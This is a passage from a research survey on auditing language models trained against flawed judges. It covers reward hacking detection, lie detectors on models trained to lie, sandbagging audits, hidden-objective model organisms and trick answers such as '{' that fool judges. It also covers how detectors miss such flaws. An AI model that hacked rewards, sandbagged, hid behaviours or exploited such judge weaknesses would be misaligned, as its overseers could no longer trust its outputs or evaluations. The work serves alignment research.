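| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alarm |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The agent's errors total 120 steps, compared with 198 for Claude Code. Of the agent's 120, 82 come from the format run, where the flaw spread so slowly that the reference onset is itself uncertain. The agent's estimates fell outside the reference range in two runs, by five and six steps. Showing the simple monitor the scores didn't help, and it still missed three runs. A closing line such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious only when an assessor compares early answers with late ones.

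The agent usually compared widely spaced steps, guessed what the habit was, measured how often it occurred, and then searched the steps where it became common. In an exploratory run with another model, the agent mainly compared the first and last steps. It recognized that something was wrong but put the onset at step 631, whereas the reference onset was step 116.

The agent sometimes found the step where a flaw began but misidentified the flaw. A version using another model, Qwen3.5-397B, put the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step from the reference, but described the flaw as a format template. It also described the tone bias as excessive length. Wang and colleagues published these descriptions but did not score them. Both would probably count as misses under a rule that required the agent to identify the flaw correctly.

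The experiment also couldn't measure a false alarm rate, since hacking occurred in all six runs. The two CHERRL runs in which the policy never exploited its biased judge would have made good controls, as would the runs without an added bias. The agent could end its search without raising an alarm, but nobody has measured how often it would do so on a log without hacking.

The agent read each log after training had finished, so it could use evidence from step 200 to decide what had begun at step 86. The results therefore don't show how long it would take to raise an alarm during training. To measure that, researchers need to show it the log only up to a given step, then add later steps until it raises the alarm.

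### Lie detectors on prompted and trained models

A detector that works on one kind of flawed model may fail on another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on models instructed to lie and on models trained to lie. They count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false.

For the prompted test, the researchers told 31 models to lie about trivia questions the models could answer correctly. For the other test, they trained hidden behaviours into 13 models, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing at mathematics. One model had learned that its user was female. It used feminine endings when translating a sentence into French, but when asked about the user's gender, it said it had no information.

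Three of the detectors use the model's activations or its probabilities for certain words. The table gives their median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads activations from the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
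| Classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer, did best on trained lies, scoring 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the lying model's reasoning revealed its hidden belief. They had no better way to confirm that the model was lying, but a model that hid its reasoning could be much harder to catch.

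The drop could have causes other than training. Cooney and colleagues also gave an untrained model the gender secret as an instruction. The first probe and the classifier scored about 0.5 on that model too, so they seem to be poor at detecting this sort of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so fine-tuning is the likelier cause of its decline.

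The choice of threshold also contributed. On the trained models, the first probe had a median AUC of 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was close to chance because its threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, was wrong for these models. Even a small mistake in setting a threshold can change the results. Cooney and colleagues found that an earlier study of the same kind of probe had calculated its threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught in one test from 96% to 73.2%.

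These 13 models learned from examples, not from a judge, so the results don't show how well lie detectors would work on variants trained against degraded judges. Such a variant also may not be lying in this sense, because a policy rewarded for saying "all tests passed" may have learned the phrase without representing it as false. In that case, a lie detector that doesn't flag the claim is correct about lying but still misses the flaw. Researchers who intend to use the detector as an audit should score it on whether it catches the flaw.

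### Running a blind test

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how a test can guard against assessors who are too suspicious. One team prepared models that deliberately underperformed, along with harmless models that had odd habits. A second team, the assessors, had to tell them apart without knowing how each model was trained. The rules specified in advance how confident the assessors had to be about each kind of model, and a referee enforced them. In the first round, the assessors flagged every harmless model.

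A similar procedure would work for variants of degraded judges:

1. Someone who takes no part in the assessment gives each model a random name and removes file names, dates and any description of its judge.
2. That person mixes the variants with clean controls. Some controls should have a harmless quirk, and some should have been weakened with random noise until they are about as inaccurate as the variants.
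3. The researchers set the threshold for a flag on a separate group of models. They also fix the time limit, the permitted tools and the rule for correct identification.
4. The assessor examines one model at a time, without knowing how many are flawed, and records a probability, a description of the suspected flaw and the evidence for it.
5. Only then do the researchers reveal the labels. They report misses for each kind of flaw and false alarms for each kind of control.

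Examining the models one at a time matters because an outside auditor will usually have only one model, with no related models to compare it with. The controls should start from the same model as the variants, because false confession rates differ between models. Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours from AuditBench, none of which it had learned, and it confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. An audit that relies on confessions would therefore seem far more trustworthy with Qwen controls than with Llama ones.

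### What a flag means when flaws are rare

Tests usually contain many flawed models so that researchers can estimate the detection rate. In ordinary use, flawed models may be much rarer, which changes how much a flag means. If a share p of models has the flaw, D is the detection rate and A is the false alarm rate, then the probability that a flagged model really has the flaw is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)A)

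Suppose an audit detects 90% of flawed models and flags 5% of clean ones. For every 1,000 models, the results would be:

| Models with the flaw | Flawed models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The audit is equally good in all three rows. In a test with equal numbers of flawed and clean models, 95% of its flags were correct, but if only 1% of models are flawed, most of its flags would be wrong. A pass is still reassuring, since it lowers a model's chance of having the flaw from 1% to about 0.1%. The audit detects milder versions of the flaw less often, so both figures assume that the flaw is as strong as in the test.

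In the last row, reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of flags that are correct from 15% to 48%. But researchers would need to test 299 clean controls with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Running a second audit on the flagged models takes less work. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first audit's, about 77% of the models flagged twice have the flaw. Independence is hard to achieve because a harmless habit that misled the first assessor could easily mislead the second. The second audit should therefore use different evidence, such as matched inputs instead of another reading of the same transcripts.

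## Keeping some kinds of weakness back for the final test

A detection rate means less if the audit's designers had already seen the flaws they were testing for. Designers adjust prompts, thresholds and training data until the audit detects those flaws, and its score may then be a poor measure of how well it detects others.

Luck can inflate the score of the best audit prompt. Suppose designers try 20 prompts on the same 20 variants, which all share one flaw, and each prompt would catch half of all variants with that flaw. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will catch about 14 of the 20 by chance. Testing it on 20 new variants with the same flaw would expose the inflated score. But new variants don't help if the designers have found a cue that marks only this flaw, such as a closing line that praises the answer. The audit will keep recognizing self-praise but may still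 miss a different problem, such as an invented test report.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. Its designers tuned its instructions on 15 code directories until it gave exactly the same score as senior engineers on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, it matched the reference scores 51.9% of the time. Since the full set includes the original 15, the judge matched only about 16 of the other 39 scores, or 41%. Some of this drop may come from the reference scores themselves, because engineers scored only the first 15 directories and a model calibrated on their scores rated the rest.

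### How information about the flaws leaks

Information can leak through shared prompts. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking and found that several use the same prompt for an honest answer and a hack. A random split can therefore put the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Even without identical prompts, a detector can learn a dataset's task templates, formatting or labelling patterns.

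Shared base models and training methods cause similar problems. If every variant starts from Llama, an audit may depend on quirks specific to Llama. A mistake in the training data can also make the flawed models recognisable. Some early AuditBench models, for example, wrote the user's next message. A detector could learn to spot this instead of the planted behaviour.

Published lists of flaws make guessing easier. AuditBench describes its 14 behaviours openly, and its investigating agent succeeds if any of its ten final guesses is right. An agent that knew the list could name ten of them at random and succeed 71% of the time. The best tool tested by Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded 58.0% of the time.

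The auditor's tools can also contain such a list. Wang and colleagues gave their log-reading agent tools that check for signs of known reward-hacking shortcuts. This is reasonable for practical use, but testing the agent on familiar biases then gives less evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones.

### New examples and new kinds

Quan and colleagues measured how an unfamiliar data source affects the detection of reward hacking. They fine-tuned a small model to say whether a transcript contained it, leaving out a different one of six datasets each time. On the left-out datasets, the model's average AUC rose from 0.859 before fine-tuning to 0.895, but individual results ranged from a gain of 0.239 to a loss of 0.140.

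Changing the question format reduced detection accuracy more. A detector trained on open-ended answers had an AUC of 0.997 on new answers from the same datasets but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, where the original model had scored 0.587. A detector trained on multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on that format and 0.492 on open-ended answers. Both detectors would have seemed almost perfect if tested only on the format they were trained on.

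The AuditBench tools show a less extreme version of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned them on 12 models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours and only the weaker of two kinds of training to resist confessing. On models taught from documents and given that weaker training, tools that read or changed the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the same tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than an agent that could only chat. The tools may be overfitted to the 12 models, or the stronger training may defeat them. Another tool, which asks the model to continue many passages of plain text, transferred well among models taught from documents, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6%.

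A separate experiment gave AuditBench's agents a small specialist judge that scored answers for signs of misalignment. The judge was trained on conversations covering four of the behaviours and could recognize behaviours in new conversations moderately well, with an AUC of 0.77. In an early trial, it seemed to raise the agents' success rate from 48% to 60%, but the overall gain disappeared with more runs. The judge clearly helped with one behaviour from its training and clearly hurt with another, which the agents had usually identified without it. On two behaviours absent from its training, success rose by 4 points on one and fell by 16 on the other, but with 25 runs per behaviour, neither change is distinguishable from chance.

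Methods that train a model to report its own hidden behaviour need many different models as well as many prompts. *WaXup* (2026) describes such a method with 520 training models. By step 300, each had been used about 18 times, and the method quickly memorized them even though the questions changed. *WaXup* averages the weights of training models to create more. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better transfer from six categories of planted behaviour to AuditBench. For 50 of the 56 models, at least one report named the hidden behaviour.

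Researchers can also hold back other parts of an experiment, such as the judges. The forecasts by Lyu and colleagues also held for three judges kept back for testing, but the 14 tricks were already familiar.

### Reserved biases and what transferred

Researchers can hold some flaws back from both the model's training and the audit's development. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 for the four-team auditing exercise mentioned earlier, in which the model had the hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt that model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

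Like the original, the replication first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It then rewarded the model for exploiting 46 of them and reserved five for testing. The researchers tried to remove every training conversation in which a reserved bias was relevant.

One version of the model, trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), exploited both the trained and the reserved biases more often than before. Another version, trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, exploited the trained biases more but the reserved ones less. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some conversations in which a reserved bias was relevant but unused, so imitation taught the model to ignore it. If so, those conversations made transfer to the reserved biases look worse than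 it was.

The documents had already described the reserved biases, so the researchers ran a harder test that introduced new biases through news articles in the prompt. The model became only slightly more likely to follow a preference when the article attributed it to a reward model rather than to someone else, such as a mathematician. In the original model, this difference had grown by 11 percentage points during training.

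The biases also may not be separate kinds of flaw. The replication found one internal feature that became active when the model added country populations, used needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. An audit that detects this feature could catch a bias held back for the final test even if it couldn't catch an unrelated flaw.

### Split Personality Training

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, used the replicated model to test an audit on biases absent from the audit's training data. They trained a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model answers. The adapter then switches on, and the model reviews its answer in the voice of an honest second personality and marks it pass or fail.

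One reviewer was trained on answers from an ordinary Llama model. Another was trained on answers from the flawed model, except those on four topics related to reward hacking, including flattery.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% |
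| Adapter trained on the flawed model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% |

This is strong transfer to unseen biases, but the test was easier than it may appear because the flawed model had read descriptions of the biases. Its reviews often cited the fictional study in those documents. A policy trained against a degraded judge would normally have no such description to recall. Also, the 1,000 to 2,000 answers in each condition all came from one flawed model, and Dietz and colleagues trained each adapter only once.

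The reported result for each adapter is the best from two to four wordings of the review instruction. For the adapters trained on the flawed model's answers, accuracy varied by up to 9 points between wordings. Choosing the wording on separate models would have given a fairer estimate.

Transfer also failed for one topic, fabricated statistics. In experiments with smaller models, reviewers were very poor at detecting these unless their training included examples. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, so the reviewer has no hidden knowledge to report.

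### A split across five kinds of degradation

This exception is a reason to keep back a kind of weakness that could lead to fabrication. Researchers could first develop an audit on variants trained against biased judges and judges with limited capability, which are relatively easy to produce with existing recipes. They could then choose between finished versions of the audit using variants trained against judges that ignore one quality. Variants trained against judges with hidden information would be kept back until the final test.

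Random noise belongs in every part of the split because it mainly produces weakened models, which help to measure false alarms. The sealed part needs new noise-trained models and new clean controls. The other four kinds can rotate:

| Round | Develop the audit on | Choose the final version on | Seal until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bias, limited capability | Ignored quality | Hidden information |
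| 2 | Limited capability, ignored quality | Hidden information | Bias |
| 3 | Ignored quality, hidden information | Bias | Limited capability |
| 4 | Hidden information, bias | Limited capability | Ignored quality |

Each round must start from the same untrained detector and use a fixed rule for choosing prompts and thresholds. This is practical for automated methods such as the fine-tuning in *RH-Detect*. It works less well when people design the audit by hand, because they remember the kinds of weakness they saw in earlier rounds. A different team could handle each round, or the researchers could keep one kind hidden until the final test instead of rotating.

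Before any variants are sealed for the final test, someone outside the design team should compare what the variants learned. A judge that favours length and a judge that ignores accuracy can both teach a policy to pad its answers. Variants that pad their answers should go on the same side of the split, whichever judge produced them.

Each kind of weakness should also appear with the same tasks and base models where possible. Quan and colleagues found that the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on two datasets of long sessions with software tools. Those datasets also differed in task, type of hack and labelling, so they could not attribute the drop to any one difference. A failure on the kind held back would be similarly hard to explain if hidden information appeared only in programming tasks and bias only in essays. A second test could then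 change the base model or the task, since an audit might handle an unseen flaw in Llama but not in Qwen.

### Why the number of kinds limits the conclusion

Suppose the audit's detection rate averages 80% across many possible kinds of flaw, with a standard deviation of 20 points between kinds. If researchers test K kinds with n variants of each, auditing each variant once, the standard error of the average they measure is

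√(s²/K + w/(Kn))

Here s is 0.2, and w, the average variance between variants of the same kind, is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.12.

| Kinds | Variants of each | Total variants | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 10.6 points |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 7.2 points |

Spreading the original 100 variants over more kinds of weakness improves the estimate considerably, while using ten times as many variants of the same kinds barely improves it. Collecting more transcripts from each variant would help even less. Counting ten trigger words as ten kinds would not help either if one cue exposes them all.

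A perfect result on four kinds of weakness is weak evidence about others. An audit that handles only 47% of all kinds would pass four randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that an audit handles at least 90% of kinds, researchers would need 29 successes in a row. Both calculations assume a random sample from the flaws that ordinary training produces, and nobody has a list to sample from. It is safer to report a separate result for each held-back kind and make no claim about an average over all possible flaws.

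### The cost of sealing

Each test on a held-back kind of weakness makes that kind less useful for later tests. If designers see the result and change the audit, they have used that kind for development. Even if they see only a pass or fail, repeated attempts make a pass by chance more likely. If a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing, ten independent attempts give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

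Wahi's system limits the leak by fixing the split at the start and releasing only the overall pass rate on the reserved cases. On the largest set, scores rose by 11.1 points on the 81 development cases and 10.5 points on the 19 reserved cases, which is some evidence of real improvement. Most of the other sets reserved only four to eight cases, so a single case moved the score by 12 to 25 points. A kind of weakness held back for the final test therefore needs enough variants to give a useful result the first time it is used.

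Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out. An automated auditor can start again with no memory of the game, but its designers still remember what it missed. Researchers should decide in advance how many times they will open each sealed set and who will hold the labels until then. They can publish a hash of the labels beforehand, as with the specification.

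Sealing a kind of weakness also keeps useful examples out of development, so an audit built on two kinds may be worse than one built on four. After the final test, designers can rebuild the audit using the sealed kind, but they will need another unseen kind to test how well the new version handles unfamiliar flaws.

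## Which judge weaknesses produce realistic failures

Even a sealed kind of weakness is one that researchers chose. An audit that catches it may still miss the flaws that models pick up in ordinary training, so it matters how closely the two resemble each other. Nobody can score realism as a whole, but researchers can check five parts of it separately:

| Question | How researchers can check |
|---|---|
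| Do undegraded judges make this error? | Show ordinary judges answers designed to trigger it |
| Does the policy find it without being shown? | Train without seeding the behaviour |
| Does the behaviour resemble failures from ordinary training? | Compare the variant's answers with those of policies that exploited an ordinary judge |
| Is general ability intact? | Test the variant and the clean control on unrelated tasks |
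| Does training leave traces that make detection too easy? | Create the same flaw at the same strength in several ways and compare detection rates |

### Errors that ordinary judges make

Some judges accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language-model judges ten such answers, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:". Each judge also saw the question and the correct answer. The table shows how often the judges accepted the empty answers across five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions, and how well they agreed with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

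| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | Not reported |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Agreement with people on ordinary answers does not protect a judge from these errors, and neither does size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the error rate was low at 7 to 14 billion parameters and higher at both 3 and 72 billion. Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's average error rate to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's to 40.4%.

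A judge's errors depend on its prompt as much as on its model. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out and showed Qwen2.5 72B only the two answers, its error rate on school word problems fell from 87.6% to zero. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the same model with other prompts, symbols and problems, and it accepted symbols such as "{" only 0.4% of the time. Researchers who want to imitate a natural error should therefore measure it with the real judge's prompt.

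Newer judges may also be less likely to accept lone symbols as correct answers. Zhao and colleagues almost eliminated the error in Master-RM, which they made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on existing grading data plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. When Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from 2026, it accepted essentially only one of their 14 trick strings. Researchers may therefore learn more about the judges of 2024 and 2025 than about current ones from variants that answer "{".

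Several injected biases closely resemble natural ones. The rule that accepts any answer containing "Certainly" resembles the stock-opener error, and the bonus for self-praise resembles a judge's acceptance of bare claims that an answer is correct. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted such unsupported explanations 61.6% of the time. However, a natural judge might accept a trick on only some problems, while an injected rule typically accepts it every time, which makes it easier to exploit, as in the "python" experiments.

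Randomly flipping a judge's verdicts looks much less realistic, because real judges' errors follow patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. The errors of checking programs follow patterns too. Huang and colleagues found that three common programs failed to recognize 14% of correct mathematical answers on average, mostly because of unusual formats, and missed more as the model producing the answers became stronger.

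### Whether policies find these errors unaided

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem by accident when one of their training runs collapsed. The Qwen2.5 72B judge kept rewarding stock openers, so the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. In this run, mentioned earlier, 94% of outputs read "Thought Process:".

Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a checking program and passed every answer the program rejected to a small judge model for a second opinion. They had fine-tuned the judge, raising its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on those difficult cases. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell. The policy had started answering with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

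The original judge, before fine-tuning, also accepted such strings in tests, but the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to discover it. Later work by Lyu and colleagues on exposure suggests another explanation, since the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" far more often.

Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policy produced only 5 trick answers in 76,800 attempts and exploited nothing. But its training stopped at step 300, before Huang and colleagues saw exploitation begin, and it had 1.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. A small policy's failure to find a trick in a short run is weak evidence that the trick is unrealistic. Other policies find tricks sooner. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that took over within about 170 steps.

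There is less evidence outside mathematics and science. Wahi used a language model to improve another model's instructions, with a judge scoring the results. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and the optimizer learned to start every explanation with a standard preamble full of them. Nobody had planted this bias, which closely resembles the lexical bias in CHERRL. However, the optimizer rewrote prompts instead of training a policy, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning would learn the same strategy.

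### Natural and hand-placed errors side by side

Yue and Vance (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer the judge accepted earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned half a point. Models trained with lenient judges learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance also tried stricter versions that accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

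The strict judges had an unplanned weakness, which was that they rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training against any of four such judges, Llama refused to answer 89% to 98% of questions about former-state capitals it had known, though it had not seen these questions in training. It refused only 1% to 6% of questions about present-day capitals.

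Yue and Vance then removed the judge and copied its verdicts by program. Copying the rejections of one judge, Mistral, reproduced the refusals. The training set contained only 12 former-state capitals that the model answered correctly, so the researchers could change those 12 verdicts by hand and leave everything else alone:

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | New former-state capitals Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
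|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

This is good evidence that a hand-placed error can have the same effect as a natural one if it affects the same answers. Random errors were a poorer substitute. With random rejections that made the models abstain equally often, Llama refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen refused 19%.

Errors on isolated answers did not spread in this way. One artificial judge used a hash of the question and answer to decide which wrong answers to accept, so its errors were consistent but had no pattern. After the model trained against it, this judge accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorized individual errors. For auditors to find a flaw on new questions, the judge's errors need to follow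 something the model can recognize, such as a topic or a style of answer.

The result also complicates an earlier finding by Egashira and colleagues. In their arithmetic experiments, a judge that wrongly rejected a format only delayed learning, because the policy could switch to another format. A policy can't change a question's topic, so when a judge rejects correct answers on one topic, the policy's best option may be to stop answering.

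### Whether general ability survives

The refusing models could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama answered 95% of the refused questions correctly. The loss also didn't show up in average scores. Per 100 new questions, models trained against the strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, and those trained with random rejections refused 26.6. Auditors would have to check individual topics to see the difference, which makes this a demanding and realistic test.

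Many models with taught flaws are in worse condition than the models they were trained from. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment compared the two in the post *your model organisms might be fried*, using publicly released model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw). Most had kept their general knowledge, but they followed instructions less well and their preferences between outcomes were much less consistent. Some also repeated their training material unprompted. Of 18,584 completions from AuditBench models based on Qwen, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI model or laboratory from the training documents. One of AuditBench's developers pointed out in reply that *AuditBench* had reported its main results on Llama models instead. Another reader thought that most of the evidence, apart from the preference measure, was weak.

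*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when researchers ask them the same question repeatedly. If a variant does this, a high rate of bad answers doesn't prove that it has a stable habit or aim.

Such damage is avoidable. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that deliberately underperforms on hard security problems but stays close to its original on general tests. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) provides some evidence about which kind of training does the harm. It measured a model after each stage of training and found that training on invented documents and imitation made the model's preferences less consistent, while the reinforcement learning that followed did little more damage. This is encouraging for training against degraded judges, though the evidence comes from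 a single training pipeline.

When a policy is trained against a degraded judge, its loss of ability may also be part of the failure. If the policy stops solving problems because the judge accepts "{" as an answer, its drop in accuracy is realistic. The clean control can show whether the training recipe, rather than the judge, caused the drop.

### Same flaw, same strength, different detectability

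Minder and colleagues, whose work on activation differences was discussed earlier, showed that teaching a model a flaw directly can leave obvious internal traces. It was unclear how much this depends on the teaching method, because stronger flaws are also easier to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of method and strength by using seven methods to give models the same flaw at about the same strength.

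They trained 61 models, starting from OLMo2-1B or Gemma 3 1B, to have one of three harmless quirks. Some believed false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines in military conversations. The seven methods were:

- imitation of example conversations, with or without unrelated conversations mixed in
- training on invented documents, with or without unrelated text mixed in
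- preference training (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, with or without unrelated pairs mixed in
- integrated preference training, in which the researchers put the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's development

The researchers adjusted the amount of training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In OLMo, the quirks appeared in roughly 30% of relevant answers for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. Within each group, nearly all models were within 6 percentage points of the one with integrated training. The researchers also checked that the quirks rarely appeared elsewhere. Their main results exclude the submarine models taught from documents, because a reader could identify that quirk too easily from ordinary outputs.

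They then tried four ways of reading the models' activations. In the main tests, an investigator that didn't know the quirk interpreted the results of two of them. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the other, called steering, the researchers exaggerated the difference between the quirky model's activations and the original model's, then looked at how the answers changed. The last two methods, called lenses, translated activations into words, and the researchers scored how many of the words related to the quirk.

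Equally strong quirks were much easier to detect in some models than in others. Integrated preference training generally produced the quirks that were hardest or second hardest to detect with the oracle and steering, but the ranking of the other methods changed with the quirk, the base model and the detection technique. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

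The researchers also made 96 further models by distillation, in which a clean model learns from the outputs of a quirky one with a different base model. These were much harder to detect at the same strength of quirk:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Average success of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| The seven training methods together | 41.1% |
| Integrated preference training alone | 10.8% |
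| Distillation from a model taught by conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model taught by documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model with ordinary preference training | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a model with integrated preference training | 4.8% |

An oracle tested only on models taught by conversations could thus look far better than one tested on distilled models, even though the flaws were equally strong in both. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing in unrelated data to remove traces, but this was unreliable. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it made detection harder in two, easier in two, and little different in four. Even a new set of training data for the submarine quirk changed the results.

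The experiments used small models and harmless quirks. Szablewski and colleagues matched strength within each quirk but didn't vary it, so they can't say how strength and training method interact.

### Validating more than the planted behaviour

Wang, Bau and Wallace, in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check more than whether the planted behaviour appears. They propose three groups of criteria:

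| Criterion | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is present | How often it appears with its trigger, and how rarely without it |
| Ability is intact | Tests of general knowledge, subject knowledge and conversation |
| Outputs are natural | Whether a judge can tell the model's written reasoning from the original's, and how many words decoded from its activations relate to the flaw |

They rescale the ability and naturalness scores so that 1 means indistinguishable from the original model. They applied these checks to Pando, a released set of models with hidden decision rules, and found that conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original's and the naturalness of the reasoning to 47%. One model, trained to answer only yes or no, gave no explanation when asked for one. Retraining 80 of the models on the same rules with preference pairs recovered much of the loss.

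The researchers also compared imitation with preference training on Llama-3.1-8B, using three planted medical biases. The table shows averages across the models that reliably showed their bias.

| Planted bias | Medical accuracy, imitation | Medical accuracy, preference training | Combined score, imitation | Combined score, preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
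| Patient's race | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Patient's gender | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Preference training did less damage for all three biases. The comparison is imperfect because the preference recipe included a term that rewards imitating the preferred answer. Without that term, the age bias appeared in an average of 17% of relevant answers instead of 63%. Adding a KL penalty to imitation did not reproduce the advantage of preference training, so staying close to the original model probably doesn't fully explain it.

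Mixing in ordinary conversations made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models copied the style of the added data, for example by using more bullet points. Their activations had shown almost no traces of the biases before the mixing, so there was little to fix. Interpolating towards the original weights gave the best combined scores.

A damaged model can be harder to audit. When Wang, Bau and Wallace tested 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, one of the lenses recovered more of the quirk from models with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). An audit can therefore look too good because of training traces or too bad because of damage. The evidence is only correlational, and the researchers warn that training models to score well on these checks could make the scores misleading.

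### What may carry over to degraded judges

Neither study trained a policy on a judge's scores for the policy's own answers. Preference training comes closest, but it uses a fixed set of answer pairs. Szablewski and colleagues expect that flaws learned through reinforcement learning might leave a different kind of trace.

Training against a degraded judge may leave fainter traces. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled models are hard to detect because they learn the quirk from a model's normal outputs instead of from artificial-looking text. A policy trained against a judge learns from its own answers, which should be even more normal for it. Seeding weakens this argument, and so does a judge that rewards one feature on every question, for the reasons given earlier.

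The methods should carry over more safely than the numbers. Researchers could train three models to praise themselves, one with a biased judge, one on preference pairs and one by imitation, stopping each when 20% of its answers contain self-praise. They could then run the same detectors on each model and on a clean control for each training method. If the model trained with the biased judge were much harder to catch, existing results on taught flaws would probably overstate how well audits work on models trained by reward.

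### Comparing the five weaknesses

For each of the five weaknesses, evidence is missing on at least one question. Nobody has compared the internal traces the weaknesses leave, so the table covers the other four questions.

| Weakness | Do ordinary judges have it? | Does the policy exploit it unaided? | Resemblance and effect on ability | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Seldom in pure form | There is nothing to exploit | Slower learning, with occasional wider damage | Strong on the effects of training, weak as a picture of real judges |
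| Bias | Yes, towards openers, symbols and keywords | Often, if the feature is common enough | Close for stock phrases; effects range from mild loss to collapse | Strong in arithmetic, moderate for graded answers |
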